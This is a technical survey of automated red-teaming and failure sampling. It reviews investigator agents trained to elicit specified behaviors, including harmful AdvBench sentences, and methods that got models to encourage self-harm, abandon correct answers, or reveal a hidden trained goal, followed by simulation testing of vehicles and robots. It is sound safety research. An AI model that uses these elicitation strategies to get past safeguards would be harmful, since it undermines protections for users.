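In quality-diversity search, the developer chooses broad categories, and any failure within a category counts. In elicitation, the developer instead specifies one behavior, such as endorsing a particular misconception, and the searcher must find prompts that elicit it. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) trains searchers, called investigators, for this task. An investigator receives a description of a behavior and writes a single prompt. Because it trains on thousands of behaviors, it can handle a new one without starting a new search.

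In the simplest version, the behavior is an exact text that the target should write. Many prompts can produce the same text. For example, a searcher could get the second half of a proverb by supplying the first half or by asking the target to repeat the second half.

### The objective and the posterior

Let m(y|x) be the probability that the target writes the text y after the prompt x, and let m(x) be the probability it gives to the prompt itself. The searcher writes x with probability π(x|y). Averaged over the searcher's prompts, the objective is

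E[log m(y|x)] + β₁H(π) + β₂E[log m(x)].

The first term rewards elicitation, the second is an entropy bonus, and the third rewards fluent prompts.

If both weights are 1, the objective is the average of log m(y|x) + log m(x) − log π(x|y). The product m(x)m(y|x) equals m(y)m(x|y), where m(y) is the total probability of y over all prompts and m(x|y) is the posterior, i.e. the probability that the prompt was x given that the response was y. Substituting this gives

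log m(y) − KL(π(x|y) ‖ m(x|y)).

The searcher can't change m(y), so the objective is highest when π equals the posterior. Sampling from the posterior is reward-proportional sampling with m(x)m(y|x) as the reward and m(y) as the partition function. A GFlowNet with that reward would have the same optimum, but Li and colleagues didn't compare their method with one.

The posterior gives little weight to prompts that ask the model to repeat y, because a prompt that contains y is roughly as improbable as y itself. Suppose such a prompt has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁵ and always produces y, while a natural lead-in has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and produces y with probability 10⁻²⁰. The lead-in is then 100,000 times as probable under the posterior.

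In the experiments, however, the weights were not 1. For ordinary web text, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, which makes the optimum proportional to

[m(y|x) × m(x)^0.1]^(1/0.6).

Fluency now counts for much less, and in the same example the request for repetition wins by a factor of about 10²⁹.

### Supervised training and preference optimization

The first stage is supervised training. Li and colleagues took existing prompts, recorded the target's responses, and trained the searcher to predict each prompt from its response. Each recorded pair is a solved example of the hard problem of finding a prompt that produces a given response, and collecting one only requires running the target on a prompt.

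This stage could be enough for a perfect learner, which would reproduce the distribution of prompts that preceded each response in the dataset. That distribution is a posterior whose prior is the dataset's mix of prompts instead of m(x). But the searcher is trained on few examples of behaviors that are rare in the data. With 25 attempts at each of 574 harmful sentences, it found a working prompt for only 2.6% of them.

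The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. The searcher writes several prompts for the same response, and the better prompt in a pair is the one that makes the target model more likely to give that response. Training raises the probability of the better prompt relative to the worse one. Comparing prompts this way requires the target's token probabilities, which are often unavailable for commercial models.

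DPO approximates RL with a KL penalty, but two details of this version make it more likely to collapse. The program uses only the order of the two scores, so a prompt that works with probability 0.51 always beats one that works with probability 0.50. The loss keeps falling as the searcher favors the winner more strongly, so the penalty never stops the ratio of their probabilities from growing. For harmful requests, Li and colleagues also repeated DPO up to 15 times, using the latest searcher as the reference model each time. Even with ideal training, 15 repetitions would weaken the penalty to a fifteenth of its original strength.

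Some DPO runs ended with a searcher that mostly asked the target to repeat the specified text. These prompts work because language models readily copy text in their input. A developer learns little from them about what else might lead the target to produce the specified text.

### Penalizing earlier searchers

To find other strategies, Li and colleagues trained a series of searchers with a method based on the 1956 Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which maximizes a curved function by repeatedly maximizing a linear approximation of it and averaging the answers. Here the curved part of the objective is the extra entropy, (β₁ − β₂)H(π), and its linear approximation rewards prompts that the earlier searchers were unlikely to produce.

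Each round has three steps:

1. A new searcher starts from the supervised model.
2. DPO trains it with the reward log m(y|x) − λ log p(x|y), where p is the average of the earlier searchers' distributions and λ is β₁ − β₂.
3. The new searcher joins the average, with the same weight as the others.

The first round is ordinary DPO because there are no earlier searchers to penalize. If the first searcher's prompts request repetition, the second round penalizes such requests. Active Attacks also restarts its searcher to find new exploits, but it removes the reward for old ones by retraining the target, whereas the Frank-Wolfe method leaves the target unchanged.

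With the weights used for web text, the ideal searcher in a new round would write prompts in proportion to m(x)m(y|x)¹⁰/p(x|y)⁵. If two prompts are equally good but the earlier searchers were ten times as likely to write the first, the new searcher would be 100,000 times less likely to write the first than the second. Individual rounds can therefore overshoot, but averaging across rounds is supposed to restore the balance.

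Li and colleagues describe the method as approximating posterior sampling in the long run. But the setting that gives the exact posterior, with both weights equal to 1, makes λ zero and removes the penalty, so nothing pushes later rounds to differ from the first.

### Reward and diversity on ordinary text

The first test used 4,096 responses that a version of Llama-3.1 8B without instruction tuning wrote to passages from the web. The scores in the table are log-probabilities of the desired response, so values closer to zero are better. The best score uses the most effective of 25 prompts for each response.

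| Searcher | Average score | Best score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO improved the average score but cut entropy by more than half. The second searcher moved from repetition to prompts that list facts about the subject, as a table or data sheet would. The third wrote passages that led naturally into the response. Both were less effective on average than the supervised searcher, but the fourth searcher regained most of the lost effectiveness. A longer run of nine rounds showed little improvement after about the fourth round.

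The entropy of 1.432 for all four rounds is the average of the four separate values. A real mixture has at least that much entropy, and more if the searchers write different prompts, so this figure doesn't measure the variety gained by combining them. On best score, which is more informative, the four searchers together did better than any one of them, although their average score was lower than DPO's.

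### Why several collapsed searchers can cover more than one

Suppose each strategy either always or never works for a given behavior, and that one strategy works for 80% of behaviors and another, independently, for 60%. A searcher that has collapsed onto the first strategy succeeds for 80% of behaviors, however many prompts it writes. A searcher that picks either strategy with equal probability succeeds with 70% of its prompts on average, but in 25 attempts it will almost certainly try both, so it succeeds for about 92% of behaviors.

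In this example, training for the highest average reward favors the first strategy. One model could represent both strategies, but training would have to preserve the second even as it kept losing comparisons with the first. Separate searchers can each stay narrow, and choosing among them provides the variety.

Like the other trained searchers, the mixture still misses strategies that never appear in the samples. Li and colleagues also limited prompts to 128 tokens and excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which made unusual prompts even rarer.

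A developer also can't infer the posterior from the mixture's proportions. After four rounds, each searcher supplies a quarter of the prompts, even if its strategy accounts for a tiny share of the posterior. The posterior itself depends on the probability the target model assigns to a prompt's text, which may differ greatly from how often users would write that prompt.

### Harmful requests

Li and colleagues ran two sets of tests from the public AdvBench collection on their target model, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B. One set had 574 harmful sentences for the model to write word for word, and the other had 50 requests that it should refuse. The table gives the share of tests in which at least one of 25 prompts succeeded, with entropy in parentheses.

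| Searcher | Exact sentences | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2.6% (0.354) | 42% (0.333) |
| Round 1 (DPO) | 98.8% (0.107) | 98% (0.299) |
| Round 2 | 95.3% (0.483) | 88% (0.287) |
| Round 3 | 97.6% (0.644) | 80% (0.394) |
| Round 4 | 98.1% (1.697) | 86% (0.551) |
| All four rounds | 97.7% (3.416) | 98% (2.079) |

The 100% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from a separate result for a DPO searcher without the later rounds. Like any success rate, it doesn't measure how many of the target's weaknesses the search found.

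Higher entropy didn't always mean new strategies either. In the printed examples for exact sentences, the prompts from all four searchers are requests to repeat the sentence, and those from later searchers add redundant or garbled words. The examples for the 50 requests vary more, with role play in the first two rounds and demands for a brief example in the last two.

The entropy of 3.416 for the combined searchers is also puzzling. An equal mixture of four distributions can exceed their average entropy by at most log 4, so the figure should be at most 2.7, even in bits. It may come from the earlier, more varied version of each searcher that Li and colleagues used for the penalty. They had found that a fully trained DPO searcher was too narrow for this purpose, because it gives almost no probability to a new wording of its own trick, and the reworded trick therefore escapes the penalty.

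Several choices made these tests easier. A language model generated the 5,000 training examples after being shown the test items, three at a time, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their grader for the 50 requests produces some false positives. The supervised stage used WildChat, a collection of real conversations that may include people's attempts to get past safeguards. When Li and colleagues replaced it with synthetic conversations, the success rate on Llama-3.1 8B stayed at 100%, but the rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the search had not targeted, fell from 26% to zero. Human attacks in WildChat may therefore explain some of the transfer to other companies' models.

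### Hallucinations and unusual behaviors

Most behaviors can't be specified as an exact text. For these, Li and colleagues used a rubric, a question about the response together with the answer they wanted. One searcher writes a response that fits the rubric, and a second finds a prompt that elicits that response. In a preliminary test, a single searcher trained with DPO to go directly from rubric to prompt scored −1.13, no better than after supervised training alone. Splitting the task improved the score to −0.70.

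The hallucination test used 3,600 false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. With 25 attempts at each answer, the supervised searcher succeeded for 81.7% of them, DPO for 83.7%, and a mixture of searchers for 85.2%. Pooling 25 attempts from each of three searchers raised the rate to 93%, but some of this gain may come from the extra attempts, since Li and colleagues don't report how a single searcher does with 75. When both had 25 attempts, the mixture did only 0.3 percentage points better than the best single searcher.

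Some of these successes aren't clearly hallucinations. In one printed example, the prompt is a first-person story about a vampire bite. The target continues the fiction, and its continuation counts as support for the false claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires.

The other test used 3,804 descriptions of symptoms from the DSM-5, a manual of psychiatric diagnoses. The supervised searcher succeeded on 75.5% of them, DPO on 80.6%, and the combined searchers on 80.7%. The printed prompts from all three rounds ask the target to rewrite a text about someone who can't discard possessions. A target that complies is following instructions, so a developer might not regard the result as a failure.

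The later rounds may have made so little difference because λ was only 0.1 in these two tests, compared with 0.5 for ordinary text and 2.0 for the 50 harmful requests. The paper gives no entropy figures for either test, so it is unclear whether the later searchers at least found more varied prompts for the same behaviors.

### When the reward is almost always zero

An RL searcher that learns from sampled replies has no reward to learn from if the behavior appears in only one reply in a million. Transluce's next project addressed this problem with the propensity bound, which 3Blue1Brown's careers page, *3b1b Talent*, describes as a lower bound on how often and how strongly a target model's responses meet a written criterion. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that the method gives the searcher a smoother reward by sampling from a separate proposal model.

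A simple bound of this kind works as follows. Suppose the proposal model writes only responses that show the behavior, each with probability b(y). The probability that the target shows the behavior after prompt x then satisfies

log P(behavior | x) ≥ E[log m(y|x) − log b(y)],

where the average is over the proposal model's responses. The program calculates how probable these responses are under the target, instead of waiting for the target to write them. It can therefore distinguish a prompt that works once in a million replies from one that works once in a billion, although a few ordinary samples would show nothing for either. The elicitation reward for an exact text is the special case in which the proposal model always writes the same response. If the proposal model misses common forms of the behavior, the bound can be far too low.

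With this reward, Transluce found ordinary-seeming prompts that led open-weight models to encourage self-harm. The targets included models from the Llama and Qwen families and DeepSeek-V3. Schwettmann cautions that such searches don't show how likely these situations are in real use, and Transluce is building simulated users to help estimate that likelihood.

In July 2026, Transluce released a catalog of more than 1,300 behavior patterns from six open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) describe failures that include inventing a name for the user, answering an English question in Russian, and encouraging suicide. They used one search that drew on the target model's internals to evolve prompts toward a behavior, and another that generated and tested large numbers of prompts. They then grouped similar prompts into patterns and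 sampled many more replies to estimate how often each behavior occurs. Some behaviors appeared in about 1% of replies and others consistently.

The searches often exploited gaps in the rubrics, especially for behaviors that were hard to elicit. An early judge for self-harm, for instance, counted advice to apply ice to the skin as an example of the behavior. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review the transcripts over several rounds and revised each rubric until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'. The catalog shows that automated searches can find many kinds of failure besides toxicity, but it doesn't compare training objectives. Its variety may come mostly from searching for many different behaviors.

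### Comparisons on failures other than toxicity

Few studies compare a diversity-seeking objective with a reward-maximizing one on failures other than toxicity. Li and colleagues come closest with their hallucination and symptom tests, but they report success rates without measuring variety.

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared reward maximization with supervised training on reversed pairs. One task was to make a target abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and another was to make it forget a preference the user had stated earlier. The RL searcher succeeded 45% of the time on the first task and 19% on the second, using the better of two RL versions for each of five targets. The supervised searcher averaged about 10% on the first and zero on the second.

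The RL searcher had no KL penalty and tended to converge on a single pattern. In the first task, it accused the target of having just made a mistake, which worked 51.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues observed that the supervised searcher's prompts were more varied, but they give no diversity score. For forgotten preferences, the fixed tests from an existing benchmark still found more failures than the RL searcher on three of the five targets. There were only 20 such tests, so these rates are imprecise.

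Huang and colleagues also trained separate searchers on one conversation each. The searchers settled on different patterns and succeeded about 30% of the time on average across all 73 conversations, though some of the patterns rarely worked on other conversations. Different training examples can therefore produce a varied set of collapsed searchers without a Frank-Wolfe penalty.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested agents that investigate a model by talking to it and using analysis tools. Their task was to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into the model. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and often fixated on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Repetition could account for much of the increase, since four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43%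 of the time.

Other recent tools vary the situations in which a specified failure might occur. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) generates many scenarios for one behavior and measures how frequent and severe the behavior is across them. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of user queries that lead a model to violate a written description of its intended character. A category can cover many phrasings of the same request, so merely rewording one prompt doesn't make the findings look more varied.

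## Sampling failures of simulated vehicles and robots

Engineers who test vehicles in simulation can write down exactly which distribution of failures they want, because a collision is easy to detect and a probability model describes everything that might disturb the vehicle, such as sensor errors. For some small systems, they can also check how closely the failures found by a search match that distribution. The distribution is harder to specify in behavior elicitation, where rubrics can have gaps and nobody knows how often real users would write a given prompt.

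### The failure distribution

A disturbance sequence x lists what goes wrong at each step of a run, for example the error in a car's estimate of where another car is. The disturbance model gives the sequence a probability p(x), and the simulator determines whether it causes a failure. Let F(x) be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The failure distribution is the probability of each sequence given that the run fails:

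p(x | failure) = p(x)F(x) / Z.

Z is the sum of p(x)F(x) over all sequences, which is the probability that a random run fails. Sampling from the failure distribution is therefore reward-proportional sampling with p(x)F(x) as the reward. The failure distribution is also a version of Dymetman's filtered model, with the disturbance model replacing the reference language model.

If 80% of the collisions in such a sample happen during lane changes, then lane changes account for 80% of the collisions that the disturbance model predicts. The proportions in a red-teaming searcher's results can rarely be interpreted this way.

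The simplest way to sample failures is to simulate random disturbances and keep the runs that fail. This takes 1/Z runs per failure on average, which is too many for a reliable system.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for the most likely failure instead of sampling from the failure distribution. A reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbance at each step and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward. If the run ends in failure, the agent also gets a bonus. Otherwise it gets a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as the closest distance between two aircraft, which guides it before it has found any failure. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so with a large enough bonus, the most likely failure has the highest total reward.

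The most likely single failure may not belong to the most likely kind of failure. Suppose one collision has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and a thousand variants of a different collision each have a probability of 10⁻⁹. Adaptive stress testing (AST) should return the first collision, although the second kind accounts for 99% of the total probability of failure.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. When two aircraft get too close, the system tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. A near collision meant coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. The prototype's internal state was hidden, so the search could only choose the simulator's random seeds.

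AST found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. With the same computing time, random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters. In one case, a pilot was told to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the climb brought them closer together. In some three-aircraft cases, conflicting messages led the system to give all three pilots the same instruction, a fault the developers already knew about. Lee and colleagues also searched 2,700 encounters for cases in which only ACAS X or only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. They found 10 in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS failed.

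Each of the 200 ACAS X searches returned a single sequence, so the variety in these findings came from the different starting situations. Separately trained searchers can supply variety in elicitation in much the same way. When a search found no near collision, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed one.

In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) criticize AST for tending to converge to one failure mode. This tendency follows from AST's objective. Because the rewards are logarithms of probabilities, adding an entropy bonus of strength 1 would make the ideal agent's failures follow the failure distribution exactly.

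### Moving step by step toward failure

Delecki and colleagues sample failures with a diffusion model, a kind of neural network used in many image generators. The model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a disturbance sequence remains. It also takes as input a robustness value, which specifies how close the run should come to failure. For two cars, robustness could be the smallest distance between them.

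If failures are rare, there are none to train on at first. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) therefore approaches them gradually:

1. The program simulates random sequences from the disturbance model, measures the robustness of each run, and trains the diffusion model on the results.
2. It sets a threshold that the least robust runs fall below, typically half of them.
3. It asks the diffusion model for sequences with robustness values between the threshold and actual failure.
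4. It simulates these sequences, stores them with their measured robustness, and lowers the threshold to match the new runs.
5. It retrains the model on the stored sequences below the previous threshold, and repeats steps 3 to 5 until the threshold reaches failure.

Halving alone would be too slow for one of the test systems, a simulated lunar lander. It fails about once in 1.8 million random runs, which corresponds to 21 halvings, but the budget allowed only ten batches. The model must therefore generalize from runs that nearly fail to runs that come even closer to failure. In a small test problem, the model needed four rounds on average with a robustness input and eight without it.

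DiFS uses the disturbance model only to generate the first batch. If the diffusion model later overproduces one kind of sequence, those sequences enter its training data, and no term in the algorithm compares their frequency with p(x). A GFlowNet's loss would make that comparison for every sample. DiFS can still match the failure distribution well, but its accuracy has to come from the diffusion model, so an independent check is important.

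### Comparing the samples with brute force

Random runs that fail are exact samples from the failure distribution. With enough of them, researchers can see which failures a search has missed. Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 such failures for each of five systems: a two-dimensional test problem, a balancing pendulum, a car at an intersection, the lunar lander, and a system that keeps an F-16 fighter jet from hitting the ground. The lander required two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core.

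They then drew 1,000 samples from each trained searcher. They defined a neighborhood around each true failure, extending to the fifth-nearest other true failure. Coverage is the share of these neighborhoods that contain at least one generated failure. Density is higher when generated failures fall where true failures are concentrated.

The baselines were AST, trained with PPO, and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution (here a mixture of two bell curves) to the most dangerous samples. All methods used the same number of simulations. The table gives averages over five training runs for the two largest problems.

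| System | Method | Failure rate | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Lunar lander | AST | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | none | none |
| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| F-16 | AST | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 |

On the lander, AST had the highest failure rate but covered only 3% of the true failures. A new true failure falls into five of the 1,000 neighborhoods on average, so repeating one typical failure would cover about 0.5%. AST covered even less on the F-16. A second set of 1,000 true failures would cover about 97%, so DiFS did about as well on the F-16 as a perfect sampler.

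A search can have low coverage without missing a separate failure mode. Delecki and colleagues found distinct groups of disturbances only for the pendulum and the lander. On the F-16, AST seems to have repeated nearly the same sequence within one broad group. The comparison also favors DiFS, because AST isn't meant to reproduce the whole distribution.

In a follow-up, *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) got less favorable results from DiFS-style sampling. They trained diffusion models to generate failures from any starting positions and speeds at an intersection, with one model for each direction from which a second car could arrive. To collect true failures, they ran random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks, including 707 million runs for the rarest case.

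| Second car arrives from | Failure rate in random runs | Failure rate with diffusion | Coverage with diffusion | Coverage with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 21.3% | 0.80 | no failures found |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.60% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The diffusion model missed more than half of the neighborhoods for cars from the west. This low coverage could not be inferred from the failure rate, which was about twice the rate for cars from the north, where coverage was 0.90. After 90 hours of training, the sampler for cars from the north found failures only about six times as often as random simulation. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) applies the same three measures to compressed samplers, which help a car plan a route that avoids collisions.

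Researchers could run a similar check on language models. The questions that drew offensive replies from the Gopher chatbot before the searcher was trained are a brute-force sample of this kind. But the classifier that selected them makes mistakes, and collecting such a sample for a well-defended target could take an extremely large amount of computation.

Brute-force sampling can miss rare failure modes in engineering too. If a mode causes one failure in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 failures has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Realistic simulators are also slow, so a brute-force check is least practical for the systems that matter most.

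### A commercial truck

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied AST and DiFS to the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. The truck never collided in 2,000 random runs, which took 26 hours. If its failure rate were one in a million runs, collecting 1,000 failures at that speed would take about 1,500 years.

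After training, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs and DiFS in about 3%. Warner and colleagues report that the DiFS collisions were more varied than those from AST, which followed a similar pattern. However, DiFS produced only nine collisions, four of which they judged physically unavoidable. They attribute the other five to the planning software. Neither method's coverage can be measured without a known set of true failures to compare against.

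AST's failures were much less likely than those from DiFS, even though AST is designed to find the likeliest failures. The average log-probability was −2,870 for AST and −1,491 for DiFS. Warner and colleagues observed that AST added unnecessary noise in the wrong direction before the collision. AST's training had evidently stopped far from the optimum.

They trained AST with Soft Actor-Critic, an RL algorithm that includes an entropy bonus. With a bonus of strength 1, a perfectly trained AST would have sampled failures from the failure distribution, but they did not tune the strength. As with FlowRL on grids, rewarding randomness did not ensure a varied search.

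The disturbance model in this test also doesn't describe a real sensor. Warner and colleagues chose it as an upper limit on the errors a sensor may make, so a failure that is common under this model could be rare on the road.

### Sampling failures and repairs together

Finding failures is only half of the work if engineers also have to redesign the system. In *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023), an algorithm alternates between the two tasks. Let d be a design, such as the planned routes of a group of drones, and let C(x, d) be the cost when that design meets disturbances x, such as wind. The algorithm samples failures from

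p(x | d) ∝ p(x) exp(C(x, d)).

It then samples designs that do well against the current set of failures, x₁ to xₙ, from

p(d | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ p(d) exp(−average cost over x₁ to xₙ).

The first formula is the KL-penalized optimum with the disturbance model as the reference model and β equal to 1. It uses a graded cost instead of the yes-or-no F(x), so the scale of the cost matters. Multiplying every cost by ten would have the same effect as reducing β to 0.1.

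Dawson and Fan draw samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes small changes to a candidate and accepts or rejects each one by comparing probabilities. Z cancels in these comparisons. A chain can take a long time to cross from one failure mode to another, so they run many chains from different starting points. One version also chooses better changes by using gradients, which the simulator must be able to compute.

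Dawson and Fan's main tests involved robots searching an area for hidden opponents, drones staying within radio range of one another in wind, and power grids losing transmission lines. One baseline optimized the design for average performance under random disturbances. The other alternated between improving designs and worsening disturbances, using gradient steps without random sampling. For each final design, they compared its performance on the predicted failures with its performance under 100,000 random disturbances.

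For the drones and the power grids, the design appeared to fix every failure that either baseline predicted, but random tests still produced many bad outcomes. The sampling method predicted the worst outcomes accurately in all three kinds of test. On the power grids, its designs were more robust but had a higher best-case cost. The version with gradients needed less than half as many rounds on some problems, though each round took two to three times as long.

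Dawson and Fan describe the failures their method finds as more diverse than those the baselines find, but this test compares costs, not kinds of failure. A method could predict the worst cost correctly and still miss several other ways to fail. The 100,000 random disturbances are also too few to reliably reveal failures much rarer than one in 100,000.

Active Attacks also alternates between search and repair, but it keeps a permanent collection of successful prompts. Dawson and Fan's algorithm repairs each design against only the current failures, so a later design could bring back an earlier fault.

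Some of the results were also tested on physical robots. The hiding robots easily escaped with the original search routes but didn't escape with the improved ones. A robot arm that had knocked over a bottle while pushing it succeeded after the repair. The search for failures ran only in simulation, so it could not find faults that the simulator leaves out.

### Quality-diversity search for crashes and robot errors

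Quality-diversity search requires a list of features along which failures should differ, but no disturbance model. *CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses it to turn recordings of ordinary traffic into dangerous situations by changing how one nearby vehicle steers and accelerates. Its grid has 4,000 cells, defined by the amount of extra steering, the time of impact and the angle of impact. A collision with the tested car scores 1, and a near miss scores less the farther apart the vehicles stay.

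The table shows the share of cells that each method filled in three kinds of traffic. CMA-ES is an evolutionary algorithm that shifts its search toward the highest-scoring candidates. SVPG is an entropy-regularized RL method that trains several searchers and pushes them apart.

| Method | Turning across traffic | Changing lanes at speed | U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14% | 16% | 19% |
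| CMA-ES | 18% | 16% | 23% |
| REINFORCE, 36 searchers | 21% | 24% | 29% |
| SVPG, 36 searchers | 22% | 27% | 29% |
| CaDRE | 57% | 54% | 54% |

Entropy regularization added at most 2.2 percentage points (before rounding) to REINFORCE's coverage, which is within the variation between test vehicles. CaDRE covered about twice as many cells as REINFORCE did with or without entropy regularization, but it was the only one of these methods that used the grid during its search. A filled cell may hold a near miss instead of a collision. The tested car followed a simple rule for braking and swerving, so the results may not carry over to commercial software.

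Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, tested whether finding a variety of failures helps with repair. They searched for arrangements of objects, lighting and cameras that make AI-controlled robot arms fail. Their method, Q-DEG, sorts these environments into a grid by the model's internal activity at the start of a task, which separates situations that the model processes differently. CMA-ES, which maximized only the failure rate, found about as many usable environments as Q-DEG for two of the three models, but its environments clustered around a few arrangements.

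Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on its own successful attempts in the difficult environments. They tested it on the original tasks and on held-out environments from each search method. The table shows the average success rate over the four sets of tests.

| Model | Original | After random search | After CMA-ES | After Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | 52% | 49% | 46% | 56% |
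| OpenVLA-OFT | 61% | 70% | 65% | 79% |
| π₀.₅ | 67% | 69% | 79% | 81% |

Varied failures were clearly more useful than CMA-ES's clustered ones for two models. For π₀.₅, the difference was under two percentage points, and the version trained on CMA-ES's environments did better on CMA-ES's own tests, at 69% compared with 58%.

Q-DEG deliberately leaves out some of the worst failures. It tests the robot four times in each environment and scores the environment zero if the robot always fails, because fine-tuning needs at least one success to imitate. If the robot's true failure rate in an environment is 90%, it would fail all four trials about two thirds of the time. Q-DEG's archive is therefore better suited to fine-tuning the robot than to finding all its faults.

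Other researchers have applied quality-diversity search to physical surroundings. For example, *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) tests a walking robot's controller on difficult ground. No one yet seems to have used GFlowNets for this kind of testing. *A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics* (2025) uses them to help machines adapt to faults, not to find failures. A system such as the lunar lander, with its 1,000 known failures, would allow a direct comparison between a GFlowNet and entropy-regularized RL trained toward the same distribution.

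## Estimating how probable a rare failure is

Finding a failure doesn't show how often it will happen. If it happens once in a million random trials, a test needs about 100 million trials to measure that probability with a relative standard error of 10%, because the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. Importance sampling can need far fewer trials, since it concentrates them on failures and then corrects for that oversampling. But it is accurate only if the search it relies on covers all the important failure modes.

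### Reweighting the failures

With p(x) as the probability that input x occurs in use and F(x) as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure probability Z is again the sum of p(x)F(x). Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution π, called the proposal, and estimates Z from n draws as

(1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/π(xᵢ).

If the proposal produces an input a thousand times as often as users do, a failure on that input counts as one thousandth of a failure. The expected value of each term is Σ π(x)F(x)p(x)/π(x), which equals Z because π(x) cancels. The estimate is therefore right on average for any proposal that gives every possible failure a nonzero probability.

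The variance of the estimate depends on the proposal. The best proposal is the failure distribution itself, π(x) = p(x)F(x)/Z. Every draw is then a failure with weight p(x)/π(x) = Z, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because calculating π(x) requires knowing Z. *PosteriorBench* (2026) treats efficient sampling from π as a problem in its own right for language models.

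A GFlowNet with p(x)F(x) as its reward would be trained to sample from the same distribution. It wouldn't have to match that distribution exactly, because the weights correct for errors in its proportions. Its learned Z would also estimate the failure probability, but averaging the weights of new samples is safer, since that average has the right expected value even if training is imperfect.

The weights require both p(x) and π(x) for every failure. Researchers can compute π(x) directly when the searcher is a language model, but not for the prompts in a Rainbow Teaming archive, which come from thousands of rewrites and replacements. Adding up p(x) over a list of exploits gives only a lower bound on the failure probability, usually a tiny one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that any red-teaming method can be used for importance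 sampling as long as researchers can compute p(x)/π(x).

Red-teaming searchers still face two practical obstacles. There is no good p(x) for real users' prompts, and searchers often exclude the least likely tokens, as the investigator agents did. Any failure that needs an excluded token has zero probability under the proposal, so the estimate omits it no matter how many draws it uses.

### A precise wrong answer

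Suppose a failure has a probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, with 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ from mode A and 0.3 × 10⁻⁶ from mode B. A searcher has nearly collapsed onto mode A. It produces mode B with a probability of 0.0001 per draw and otherwise samples mode A in the right proportions.

The chance that 1,000 draws all miss mode B is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. When they do, every draw has the same weight, so the estimate is 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ with an apparent standard error of zero. In another 9% of cases, exactly one draw lands in mode B. That draw has a weight of 0.003, which adds 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the average, bringing the estimate to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. Over many repetitions the estimates average to the correct 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, but a developer who runs the test once will probably get an estimate that is 30% too low and looks exact.

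The error could be much larger. If mode B accounted for 99% of the failure probability, the usual estimate would be too low by a factor of 100 but would look just as precise.

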